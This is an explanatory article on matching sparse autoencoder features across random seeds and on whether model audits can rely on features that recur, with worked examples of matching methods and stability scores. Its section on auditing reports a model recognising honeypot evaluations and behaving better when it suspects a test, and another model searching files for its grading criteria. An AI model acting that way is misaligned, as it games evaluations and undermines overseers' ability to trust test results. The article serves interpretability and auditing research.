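# Matching features across sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds, and whether audits can afford to rely on the features that recur

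## Why train the same sparse autoencoder more than once?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a long learned list. Each entry in the list is a feature. Researchers use SAEs to study the inside of language models because many features have a readable meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe one that fires on percentage signs and another that fires on adverbs of frequency such as "often". But training starts from random numbers, and a second SAE trained on the same model and text from different random numbers learns a partly different list. Anyone who wants to use a feature as evidence about a model therefore has reason to ask whether it would turn up again, and the direct way to find out is to train the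 SAE a second time and match the two lists.

### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector of numbers, the activation vector h, which has 512 entries in Pythia-70m, a small open model. Single entries are hard to interpret because the same entry is often large in unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than h has entries by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference because only a few concepts are present on any one token, but each entry still mixes several concepts.

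An SAE is an attempt to undo that mixing. In Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* the technique goes by the name dictionary learning, and the company, which develops the Claude models, reports having found many millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the two halves of an SAE as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

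ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has one row per feature. The encoder scores each feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's row and adding the feature's bias. The sparsity rule σ then sets most of the scores to zero, which gives z, the list of feature activations. W_dec has one column per feature, called its decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activation, then adds the results and a constant vector b_dec to get ĥ, an approximation of h.

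The number of features, called the dictionary width, is much larger than the number of entries in h. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) gave their SAEs 8,192 features for Pythia-70m, where h has 512 entries, and in one configuration allowed 64 features to be active on a token.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss:

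L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α L_reg(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, which some SAEs omit, penalises activations that are not sparse, with weight α. The loss does not reward a feature for being readable or for resembling one that another SAE would learn.

Two sparsity rules matter most here. An L1 ReLU SAE sets negative scores to zero, leaves positive ones unchanged, and uses the sum of all activations as its penalty L_reg. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest scores, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty. Suppose four features have scores of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.7. The ReLU rule leaves three active and relies on the penalty to push weak ones, such as the third, down to zero during training. TopK with k = 2 leaves two active on this and every other token.

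Because of the penalty, the SAE also learns to make every active feature weaker than it should be. Suppose a single feature's direction has length 1 and the best reconstruction needs an activation of a. If the SAE gives the feature an activation of z, its L1 loss is (a − z)² + αz, which is smallest at z = a − α/2 rather than at a. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) lists removing this shrinkage among the advantages of TopK, along with direct control over the number of active features and better reconstruction at a given sparsity. However, Paulo and Belrose found that TopK features depend more on the seed than those of L1 ReLU SAEs.

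### What a seed changes

A random number generator sets the starting values of W_enc and W_dec before training. The seed is the number that determines the generator's output, so changing the seed changes the starting weights. Lim and colleagues used the seeds 42, 256 and 1024. They initialized each encoder as the transpose of its decoder, a common practice with TopK, so that one random draw determines both matrices.

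Everything else is the same in every run. The language model is frozen, so a given token in a given text always produces the same h. Lim and colleagues held the training text, its order and all the training settings constant. Gerasimov and colleagues did the same, and they also used one separate seed across all runs to randomly sample activations from a buffer. Any disagreement between two such SAEs therefore comes from the starting weights. The loss is not convex and has many local minima, so training from different starting weights can end at different minima.

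This test is narrower than an auditor might want. Two independent teams would be unlikely to train their SAEs on the same text in the same order, and Lim and colleagues note that a shared order probably makes features easier to match. These studies are therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how well the two teams' SAEs would agree.

### Why feature 3 in one run is not feature 3 in another

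Comparing two runs by index, feature 1 with feature 1 and so on, fails even when the two SAEs differ only in the order of their features. Suppose h has only two entries and SAE A has three features, p, q and r, with the ReLU rule, encoder rows equal to the decoder directions, and b_dec equal to zero. SAE B is a copy of SAE A with the features in another order.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder bias | Activation when h = (2.6, 0.8) | Position in A | Position in B |
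|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (1, 0) | −0.6 | 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| q | (0, 1) | −0.8 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| r | (0.6, 0.8) | −1.2 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 |

SAE A computes 2.0 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), a perfect reconstruction. SAE B adds the same three terms in a different order and gets the same answer, as it will for any other h. But comparing their features by position makes the two SAEs look different. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here it is 0.6 for position 1, 0 for position 2 and 0.8 for position 3. The 0.8 is the most misleading, because it exceeds the threshold of 0.7 at which studies commonly count two features as the same, even though position 3 holds two different features, r and q.

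The same holds at any width. Let P be a matrix that reorders a list, and replace W_enc with P W_enc, b_enc with P b_enc, and W_dec with W_dec Pᵀ. Both sparsity rules depend only on the sizes of the scores, not their positions, so the new activations are Pz, and the decoder returns W_dec PᵀPz = W_dec z. The loss is unchanged, so training doesn't favor any order. Paulo and Belrose use this argument, with a "shuffled" copy of an SAE, to show why comparing SAEs has to start with pairing features by similarity.

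In a ReLU SAE, doubling a feature's encoder row and bias while halving the length of its decoder direction also leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Standard training removes this freedom to rescale by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. The constraint also stops an L1 SAE from reducing its penalty by using tiny activations and very long decoder directions.

### What an auditor would do with a feature

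An auditor examining a model for harmful tendencies, usually before its release, uses features to name what the model represents and as evidence about its behaviour. To label a feature, the auditor reads the texts on which it fires most strongly and looks at which output words its decoder direction promotes. The evidence might be that the labelled feature was active when the model did something wrong, or that suppressing it changes what the model does. Some researchers have also hoped that SAEs might list every feature in a model, and so allow a check that it "will never lie". Paulo and Belrose trace this idea and point out that it presupposes a single correct list for SAEs to find.

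Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, released with the model in September 2025, shows both uses. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot of the model from post-training, the later phase of training that shapes how it behaves as an assistant. The team then compared an early snapshot with the final model to find which features had become more active on various sets of test prompts. One set consisted of "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The feature whose activity increased most on that set was labelled "Fake or suspicious content", which suggested that the model had become better at recognising tests.

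To see whether such recognition affected behaviour, the team suppressed this and other related directions while the model worked through 100 honeypot prompts. Without suppression, the model said in over 80% of cases that it seemed to be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions made such remarks rarer, and suppressing some of them increased misbehaviour, to 8–9% at most. Suppressing ten random features from the SAE with equal strength had a smaller effect on the remarks and produced no misbehaviour. Anthropic concluded that the increased activity of "Fake or suspicious content" was probably part of the reason the final model behaved better on these tests. The same features predicted only weakly which individual runs would involve misbehaviour.

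Anthropic describes one SAE and mentions no second one from another seed in its accounts of the feature comparison and the suppression experiments. How much this matters depends on the claim. The suppression result is fairly safe, since it records what happened when the team pushed the model along a particular direction, and that holds whether or not another SAE would have found the direction. Anthropic also computed a direction without the SAE, from a pair of prompts about fictional and real scenarios, and suppressing it in longer simulated conversations also led to several kinds of worrying behaviour. The ranking of features by increase is less safe, because it can include only the features this SAE found. The same is true of the finding, in the same card, that none of the features that changed over training were related to deception or secrecy. Anthropic calls these experiments far from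 airtight. An SAE trained from a second seed might have included a deception or secrecy feature, or made the absence of one more convincing.

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again describes a single SAE, this time about two thirds of the way through the model, and its description of the method mentions no second seed. The team picked features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged training transcripts on which one of them was unusually active. Using a "strategic manipulation" feature, they found an episode in which the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work. The team used the feature to find a transcript that people could then read, and a feature that exists in only one run can do that. But nobody knows what the features of another run would have flagged.

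### The consensus proposal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers who steer a model with features, or delete them, assume that the features are well defined from run to run. They want consistency between runs to become a standard measure of an SAE, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Lim and colleagues argue that if a feature recurs across seeds, its properties broadly hold beyond a single training run, which makes conclusions about the language model drawn from it more credible.

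Under the consensus proposal, auditors would ignore features that fail to recur across seeds, which neither group asks them to do. An auditor who followed it would train several SAEs that differ only in their seed, match their features, and use as evidence only those that appear in a stated number of runs, called the consensus features.

The best reason to train an SAE more than once is that a convincing label is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. An automatic labelling procedure could still give some of the features high scores, but the share of features that recurred across seeds collapsed. Recurrence doesn't prove that a label is correct, however, because Song and colleagues warn that even highly consistent SAEs can lead to plausible but wrong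 explanations.

The proposal might discard features that an audit needs. In Llama 3 8B, the largest model that Paulo and Belrose tested, autoencoders trained from two seeds shared only 30% of their features, and many of the unshared features were quite interpretable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features individually contribute little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, but are more than noise, because as a group they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. An auditor looking for a feature for concealment cannot tell from either result whether the proposal would discard it.

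The other doubt concerns cost. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs for their main experiment, each on a billion token activations from GPT-2, which is much smaller than the models developers now audit. An audit would presumably need far fewer SAEs, but even one extra seed roughly doubles the training cost. Lim and colleagues call the comparison of several seeds "notably costly" and look for ways to predict recurrence from a single run. Song and colleagues insist on consistency, but they allow that in one-off applied work the money may be better spent on longer training or a wider search over settings, as long as the researchers treat the missing comparison as a limitation.

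## How are features from two sparse autoencoders matched?

Matching starts by scoring every feature of one SAE against every feature of the other. The score can be based on the features' weights or their behaviour on text. Most studies compare decoder directions because this requires only the weights of the two SAEs. Researchers can then turn the scores into pairs in more than one way.

### The cosine matrix and nearest neighbours

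Let D_A and D_B be the decoder matrices of SAEs A and B, with one column per feature and every column of length 1. The matrix

S = D_Aᵀ D_B

holds the decoder cosine of every possible pair, so that S_ij is the cosine between feature i of A and feature j of B. Two SAEs with 16,384 features each have about 268 million such pairs. Most of the cosines are close to 0, because two directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, put the average size of the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions at √(2/(πd)), which is about 0.035 for the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m.

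Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature of A the partner in B with the highest cosine. An early forum post, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, uses that highest cosine to measure how far a dictionary contains a given feature, and calls it the maximum cosine similarity. Its average over all n features of A is the mean maximum cosine similarity:

MMCS(A→B) = (1/n) Σ_i max_j S_ij

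Researchers count an individual feature as recurring if its highest cosine similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues chose this rule because it needs little computation and gives a separate answer for each feature, so they could count the answers over many runs.

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. Among 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of a little under 0.2. But 0.7 is still a loose standard, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. A cut-off in this region is reasonable because the cosines of matched features fall into two clusters, as Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia-160m, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of stable features fell and the share of unstable ones rose for every type of SAE they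 tried, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Shares from studies with different thresholds are therefore hard to compare, though rankings within one study seem to depend less on the threshold.

### One-to-one pairing

Nearest-neighbour matching treats each feature separately, so several features of A can end up with the same partner. Hungarian matching rules this out. It pairs every feature of A with exactly one feature of B and selects the pairing π that has the highest total cosine:

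maximise Σ_i S_i,π(i)

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best of the n! possible pairings without trying them all, which would take too long. Paulo and Belrose ran it with a standard function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing.

The two methods can disagree, as they do on this matrix of decoder cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
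| A3 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching matches both A1 and A2 to B1, matches A3 to B2, and leaves B3 unmatched. The mean maximum cosine similarity is (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.75)/3 = 0.83, and all three features of A pass the threshold of 0.7.

Hungarian matching pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.95. The next best of the six possible pairings (A1 with B1, A2 with B3, A3 with B2) totals 1.85. The average cosine is now 0.65, and A3 has become an orphan. A3 has a cosine of 0.75 with B2, but pairing B2 with A1 gives a higher total because it leaves B1 for A2, which has no other good partner.

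Nearest-neighbour matching also gives a different result when it starts from the other SAE. B1 and B2 are both closest to A1, at 0.90 and 0.80, while B3's closest match is A3, at only 0.30. The average falls to 0.67, and only two of the three features pass. Jedryszek and Crook deal with this by averaging the results from the two matching directions. Hungarian matching gives the same pairs whichever SAE it starts from.

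The better method depends on the question. To check whether SAE B learned anything like A3, an auditor can use nearest neighbours, which shows that it did. But nearest neighbours overstates how much the two SAEs' lists have in common, because it counts three matches when only two features of B resemble anything in A. Paulo and Belrose consider the one-to-one pairing more principled for this reason.

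In trained SAEs, the choice of matching method has made little difference so far. Gerasimov and colleagues matched features by nearest neighbour and then again with the Hungarian method. The number of features matched by both methods, divided by the number matched by at least one, was 0.978 ± 0.001, compared with two thirds in the small example. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the Hungarian algorithm paired the vast majority of features with their nearest neighbours, and that the proportion of shared features hardly changed with the method.

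The geometry doesn't guarantee this agreement. One direction in B can lie midway between two perpendicular features of A and match both at a cosine of 0.71. The agreement would also fail if SAEs contained many near-copies of the same feature, all with the same best match. Lim and colleagues found few near-duplicates in their SAEs on Pythia-70m at any sparsity level, which probably explains why features rarely share a best match. The comparison would need to be repeated for an SAE with many duplicates.

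### Requiring the encoder to agree

Decoder cosine ignores the encoder row and bias, which determine when a feature fires. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, built an extreme case by copying an SAE and moving the encoder rows and biases from one feature to another, leaving the decoder directions in place. Each feature in the copy has a decoder cosine of 1 with its original, although the two may fire on entirely different inputs.

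Paulo and Belrose guard against this with a stricter rule. They compute one Hungarian matching from the decoder directions and another from the encoder rows, again scaled to length 1. In their notation, with the directions as columns of D₁ and D₂ and the encoder rows as rows of E₁ and E₂, the two matchings are the permutation matrices that maximise

tr(P_decᵀ D₁ᵀ D₂) and tr(P_encᵀ E₁ E₂ᵀ)

The trace adds up the cosines of the chosen pairs, so each expression is the total from the worked example written in matrix form. A feature counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Suppose the encoder matching in the example also pairs A1 with B2 (cosine 0.55) and A2 with B1 (cosine 0.78). Then A2 is shared, but A1 is an orphan because its encoder cosine is below 0.7, even though its decoder cosine is 0.80.

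Requiring features to match on both the encoder and the decoder was meant to be conservative. The encoder and decoder start as transposes of each other but can diverge during training, so the two tests are partly separate. On Pythia-160m, the encoder and decoder cosine similarities were strongly correlated, and when the two matchings gave a feature different partners, both similarities were usually low. The encoder requirement therefore probably excluded few features there that would have passed comfortably on the decoder alone.

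It can exclude a great many elsewhere. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with 1,568 features on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and scored the same SAEs in three ways across three seeds. They were testing whether a penalty on the squared size of the weights makes SAEs more consistent. With tied starting weights and decoder directions of length 1, they obtained the following averages:

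| Training | Mean maximum cosine | Features with a decoder cosine above 0.7 | Features shared under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight penalty | 0.48 | 48% | 1.7% |
| Squared-weight penalty | 0.39 | 43% | 12.5% |

Without the penalty, nearly half the features have a counterpart by decoder cosine, but almost none do under the strict rule. The penalty makes the SAEs slightly less consistent by decoder cosine but about seven times more consistent under the strict rule. Both criteria use the same decoder cosines and threshold, so the gap must come from the added encoder test or the one-to-one pairing. The pairing rarely mattered in the language-model studies, so the encoder test is the likelier cause.

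These results come from digit images and SAEs only twice as wide as their input, so they may not carry over to language models. But the gap between the two rules also appeared on Pythia-70m, where fewer than 10% of the features in unpenalised TopK SAEs passed on decoder cosine and fewer than 2% passed under the strict rule. The reported share of features that recur therefore means little without the matching rule.

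### One number for a pair of SAEs

Researchers who compare types of SAE often want a single score. Song and colleagues propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC, which is the average absolute cosine over the Hungarian pairs. For two SAEs of width n with decoder directions a_i and b_j,

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) max_M Σ_(i,j)∈M |⟨a_i, b_j⟩| / (‖a_i‖ ‖b_j‖)

where M ranges over all one-to-one pairings and ⟨a_i, b_j⟩ is the dot product. With more than two runs, they report the mean over all pairs of runs, and in their experience two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate. Despite its name, the coefficient involves no correlation between activations. The name comes from independent component analysis, an older technique for separating mixed signals.

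Pairing the features makes the score independent of their order, and dividing by their lengths makes it independent of their scale, so an SAE and its shuffled copy score exactly 1. Taking the absolute value makes the score independent of sign as well. This makes sense for methods whose components can be positive or negative, but less sense for an SAE whose activations are never negative. In such an SAE, a feature that adds the opposite vector is a different feature, so a cosine of −0.9 should not count as a close match. In the worked example every cosine is positive, so the absolute value does not affect the PW-MCC of 0.65.

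With the TopK rule, Song and colleagues reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 on Pythia-160m. It is tempting to read this as 80% of features recurring, but an average of 0.80 fits very different shares:

| Cosines of the matched pairs | Average | Share that reach 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 75% at 0.98 and 25% at 0.26 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 40% at 0.98 and 60% at 0.68 | 0.80 | 40% |

With an average cosine of 0.80, the share of pairs that reach 0.7 could be as low as just over a third. If that share is s, those pairs have cosines of at most 1 and the rest are below 0.7, so the average is less than s + 0.7(1 − s). For the average to be 0.80, s must exceed 1/3.

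Song and colleagues grouped the matched feature pairs for a TopK SAE on Pythia-160m by cosine similarity, which varied widely. Of about 16,400 pairs, 13,640 fell between 0.58 and 1. The other 2,743, about 17%, were below 0.58, including 345 below 0.2. At most 83% of the pairs can therefore have reached 0.7, but the published ranges are too broad to show how many did.

PW-MCC is useful for choosing between SAE designs, which is the main use Song and colleagues intend. It doesn't show whether a particular feature recurs, which an auditor needs to know to build a consensus set. Low scores also need careful interpretation, because even two random dictionaries score above zero when an algorithm searches for the best pairing of their features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore reports every stability score alongside the score for random dictionaries.

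### Comparing what the features do on text

The alternative to comparing weights is to run both SAEs on the same tokens and see whether two features fire together. Let z_i(t) be the activation of feature i of A on token t, z'_j(t) that of feature j of B, and z̄_i and z̄'_j their averages over all tokens. Their activation correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

corr(i, j) = Σ_t (z_i(t) − z̄_i)(z'_j(t) − z̄'_j) / √[Σ_t (z_i(t) − z̄_i)² · Σ_t (z'_j(t) − z̄'_j)²]

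The correlation between two features' activations is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations form a matrix like S, which either nearest-neighbour or Hungarian matching can turn into pairs of features.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) was an early SAE study that used activation correlation, applying it to features from a one-layer language model. Correlation is the natural choice when the SAEs come from different language models. Those models' activation vectors have unrelated coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions, so cosine similarity between decoder directions would be meaningless. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired features across models in this way. When only the SAE's seed changes, decoder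 directions are comparable, and correlation is mostly a check on the decoder matches. Lim and colleagues used it as a check and found a median correlation of 0.90 among their decoder matches.

Matching common features takes only a modest amount of data. Lim and colleagues used 1.31 million tokens of held-out text. The method requires running the language model on that text and recording the activations of both SAEs, but the calculation is small because few features are active on each token. If each SAE has 64 active features on a token, only 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs are active together on that token, out of the 67 million possible pairs between two dictionaries of 8,192 features each.

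Correlations are hard to estimate for rare features. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would fire about 13 times in a sample of 1.31 million. Suppose two such features each fire on ten tokens, always with the same strength. Their correlation is then almost exactly the number of tokens they share divided by ten, so a single token changes it by 0.1, compared with 0.01 if each fired on 100 tokens. If a feature never fires in the sample, its correlation is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Lim and colleagues require at least 100 firings for their activation statistics, which on 1.31 million tokens excludes features that fire less often than about once in 13,000.

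This limit is a problem for an audit because a feature for deception or concealment may almost never fire on ordinary text. Collecting more tokens helps in proportion to their number. An auditor could also add texts likely to activate the feature, but the correlation would then describe behaviour on those texts and could miss differences between the two features elsewhere. Decoder cosine can be computed for every feature, however rare, but training does little to settle the direction of a feature that barely fires.

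Correlation doesn't measure what a feature adds to the reconstruction. Two features can fire on the same tokens but have quite different decoder directions. Correlation also doesn't reflect how strongly each feature activates overall, because doubling one feature's activations doesn't change it.

Li, who worked with image models, combines all three properties in one measure. On token t, one feature adds the vector z(t)d to the reconstruction and its partner adds z'(t)d', where d and d' are their decoder directions. The measure is the squared difference between these vectors, summed over all tokens and divided by the summed squared size of what the original feature adds. Since both directions have length 1, it works out as

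error = 1 + m² − 2mcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of activations (like a correlation, but without subtracting the averages), and m is the size of the partner's activations relative to the original's. The error is 0 only if all three equal 1. A partner that points the same way and fires on the same tokens, but twice as strongly, has an error of 1 + 4 − 4 = 1, the same as having no partner at all.

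The formula also shows that the usual threshold, a decoder cosine of 0.7, is low. With identical activations, the error at that threshold is 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6, and rescaling the partner to the best size, m = 0.7, only reduces it to 0.51. Li predicted that removing either feature would change the image model in similar ways when the error was at most 0.25, which requires c to be at least 0.87. So a match at 0.7 can show that two SAEs found related directions, but it is weak support for treating the two features as interchangeable.

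### Comparing the contexts in which features fire

The newest proposal represents each feature by the contexts in which it fires instead of by a single direction. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, May 2026) turns a feature into a set of weighted points, one for each of the tokens on which it fires most strongly. Each point's position is the language model's activation vector at that token, and its weight is the token's share of the feature's total activation.

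Optimal transport measures how much it costs to turn one such set into another by moving weight between points. If C_pq is the distance between context p of one feature and context q of the other, and π_pq is the weight moved from p to q, the distance between the features is

W = min_π Σ_p Σ_q π_pq C_pq

The total weight that the plan π moves out of each context of the first feature must equal that context's weight, and the total it moves into each context of the second feature must equal that context's weight.

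Suppose feature A has weight 0.6 on the word "loan" in one text and 0.4 on "mortgage" in another, while feature B has 0.5 on "credit" and 0.5 on the same occurrence of "mortgage". Suppose also that the distance is 0.2 from "loan" to "credit", 0.5 from "loan" to "mortgage" and 0.6 from "mortgage" to "credit". The transport plan with the smallest total of weight times distance leaves 0.4 on "mortgage", moves 0.5 from "loan" to "credit" (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10) and moves the last 0.1 from "loan" to "mortgage" (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05), for a total of 0.15. Correlation would ignore the similarity of "loan" and "credit" because they are different tokens, whereas transport takes it into account. That might help with features whose strongest examples vary from run to run. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by the same number doesn't change the result, because the weights are shares.

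Cao and colleagues also prove that if sampling error shifts every distance by at most ε, the nearest match stays the nearest as long as it is more than 2ε closer than the runner-up. The same test would be useful with any of the other scores, since a feature with two almost equally good partners has an uncertain match even when both pass the threshold.

The transport method was designed to match features across the layers of one language model and was not tested across seeds. For each setting, a language model described the two features in each of 100 sampled matches and judged whether the descriptions were similar. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, 59% of the matches made with transport were judged similar, compared with 20% of those made with decoder cosines. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the shares were 68% and 66%, a difference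 within the margin of error.

The case for using transport across seeds is therefore weak. Decoder cosines are at a disadvantage across layers because different layers represent the same information in different coordinates, but two SAEs trained on the same layer don't have that problem. One experiment suggests that transport has some benefit within a single layer. Volunteers compared matches for features that fire on sums such as 3 + 5, without knowing which method had produced each match, and ranked the transport matches well above those based on decoder vectors. Rare features are also hard to match this way, because a feature that fires only a few times in the sample provides few contexts to compare.

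### What matching costs

Computing the cosine matrix takes about n²d multiplications for n features and d dimensions. Nearest-neighbour matching then needs only the largest entry in each row, so a program can compute the matrix in blocks and discard each block afterwards. Hungarian matching solves for all the pairs together, in time that grows with n³, so doubling n multiplies the work by up to eight. For SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B, the largest that Song and colleagues compared, one PW-MCC calculation took a few hours on a multi-core CPU. At that size the matrix has 4.3 billion entries and takes up about 17 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

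The number of comparisons also grows with the number of runs. R runs form R(R − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three runs and 36 for the nine that Paulo and Belrose used. Their strict rule doubles the work because it needs one matching for the encoder and another for the decoder. Gerasimov and colleagues had 96 SAEs, which form 4,560 pairs, and this is probably why they preferred nearest neighbours.

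At these widths, matching a handful of runs takes no more than about a day of CPU time. With about a million features, 16 times the width that Song and colleagues handled in a few hours, the cubic term alone would make one-to-one pairing take 4,096 times as long, or more than a year on the same machine. Nearest-neighbour matching would need 256 times as many comparisons, which a modern GPU can still make in minutes. For SAEs with millions of features, like those Anthropic has described for Claude 3 Sonnet, an auditor would in practice have to use nearest neighbours or apply one-to-one pairing only to the few candidates that pass the threshold.

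## Does a matched pair of features do the same thing?

A high decoder cosine similarity shows that two features point in similar directions. An auditor usually also needs to know whether they respond to the same text and whether removing either one changes the model in the same way. Researchers have tested matched pairs for both, and have also asked how high a similarity score must be to be meaningful.

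### How similar random dictionaries look

Even unrelated dictionaries score above zero, because matching picks the highest of many cosines. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.044 for the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 3.7 standard deviations about once in 9,000 draws, so the highest of 8,192 random cosines is typically about 0.17. In 128 dimensions the standard deviation doubles, and the highest cosine rises to a little over 0.3.

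An early forum post, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, shows the effect in a model with 128-dimensional activations. Some features had very similar counterparts in another dictionary, but many had best cosines of around 0.25 to 0.4, the range expected for random directions. A best cosine of 0.35 is therefore no evidence of a counterpart in that model. In 512 dimensions, the same value would be far beyond chance, at about eight standard deviations above zero.

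A random-dictionary baseline is the score that a matching method gives to dictionaries of random directions with the same width and dimension. Each method needs its own baseline. One-to-one matching has a lower baseline than nearest-neighbour matching because some features are matched to a worse partner. Taking absolute values, as PW-MCC does, raises the baseline because strongly negative cosines also count. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives the baseline for mean maximum cosine similarity from the statistics of the largest of many random cosines. The formula came within 0.03% of measured baselines in 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

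Average scores can look very different next to this baseline. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a study at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, covers SAEs trained with limited compute on stored activations. Their reconstruction could appear to have converged while their decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level. If that level were 0.17, the SAEs would have scored less than 0.173. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement in what the features did lagged behind. The conference also lists this study as *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, so the two titles count as one piece of evidence.

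Liu saw the same delay in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction levelled off after 20 passes through the data, but the mean maximum cosine of TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It reached 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random level. Liu's title and main finding are so close to those of the other ICML study that the two may not be independent.

On Pythia-410m, Liu found scores of 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level, which probably don't indicate better agreement than 2.44 times. In that model's 1,024 dimensions, an SAE with 16,384 features would have a random level of about 0.12, so even 4.7 times that would be below 0.6. A multiple of the random level shows how far a score is from chance, so a study should also give the raw score to show how similar the features are.

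A score far above random can also be an artifact of training. When Liu's training procedure restarted features that had stopped firing, the mean maximum cosine jumped to 0.888 after 10 passes, then fell below the value for SAEs trained without restarts. This may be because restarts often point dead features at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Two runs on the same data might pick similar inputs and so briefly share directions that neither SAE has learned.

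Reconstruction can converge first because very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations well. Li trained SAEs with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values, so training changed only the encoder and biases. On one layer of the vision model DINOv2, these SAEs left 10.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 4.5% for ordinary SAEs. But the frozen-decoder SAEs needed 389 active features per token instead of 76.

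Other common quality tests have the same weakness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder is kept at or near its random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while the trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Two SAEs with fully frozen decoders from different seeds would match no better than random dictionaries, because their decoders are random dictionaries. Good scores on these tests therefore give little reason to expect an SAE's features to recur.

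### Whether matched features fire together

Directions in a trained dictionary cluster together, so a feature might pass the usual threshold of 0.7 by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. For a single pair, this is a bigger worry than a chance match. Lim and colleagues had particular reason to check for it, because they had found that features in crowded parts of the dictionary recur more often than isolated ones.

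Lim and colleagues first rotated the partner dictionary at random. A rotation preserves the cosines between features within the dictionary, so the clusters stay just as tight, but it destroys any correspondence with the other SAE. If crowding alone produced matches, some features should still have matched, but none reached a cosine of 0.7. They then labelled the features closest to the rotated dictionary as stable, keeping the proportion of stable features the same as before. Crowding predicted these artificial labels no better than chance.

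Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and two SAEs trained on the same activations will both put many features where the variation is greatest. Randomly rotating one dictionary moves its features away from those directions, so it also removes any similarity that comes only from sharing them. The comparison with a rotated dictionary therefore can't rule out these shared directions as the reason the two SAEs look similar.

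Comparing activations is a better test of whether matched features do the same thing. Lim and colleagues called a feature stable, which here means that it had a match in both of the other seeds. The median correlation between stable features and their best matches was 0.90, whether the SAEs had 64 or 128 active features per token. The median was at most 0.03 when they instead compared each stable feature with its second-best match, its nearest neighbour in its own dictionary, or a random feature that fires equally often.

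Crowded features correlated more strongly with their matches than isolated features did. For the SAEs with 64 active features, the median correlation was 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of features and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. If crowded features were matching the wrong neighbour, their correlations should have been lower, so this is good evidence that most of these matches are real counterparts. The gap between 0.90 and 0.03 also suggests that the best match by cosine is usually the right feature, even where the runner-up is close.

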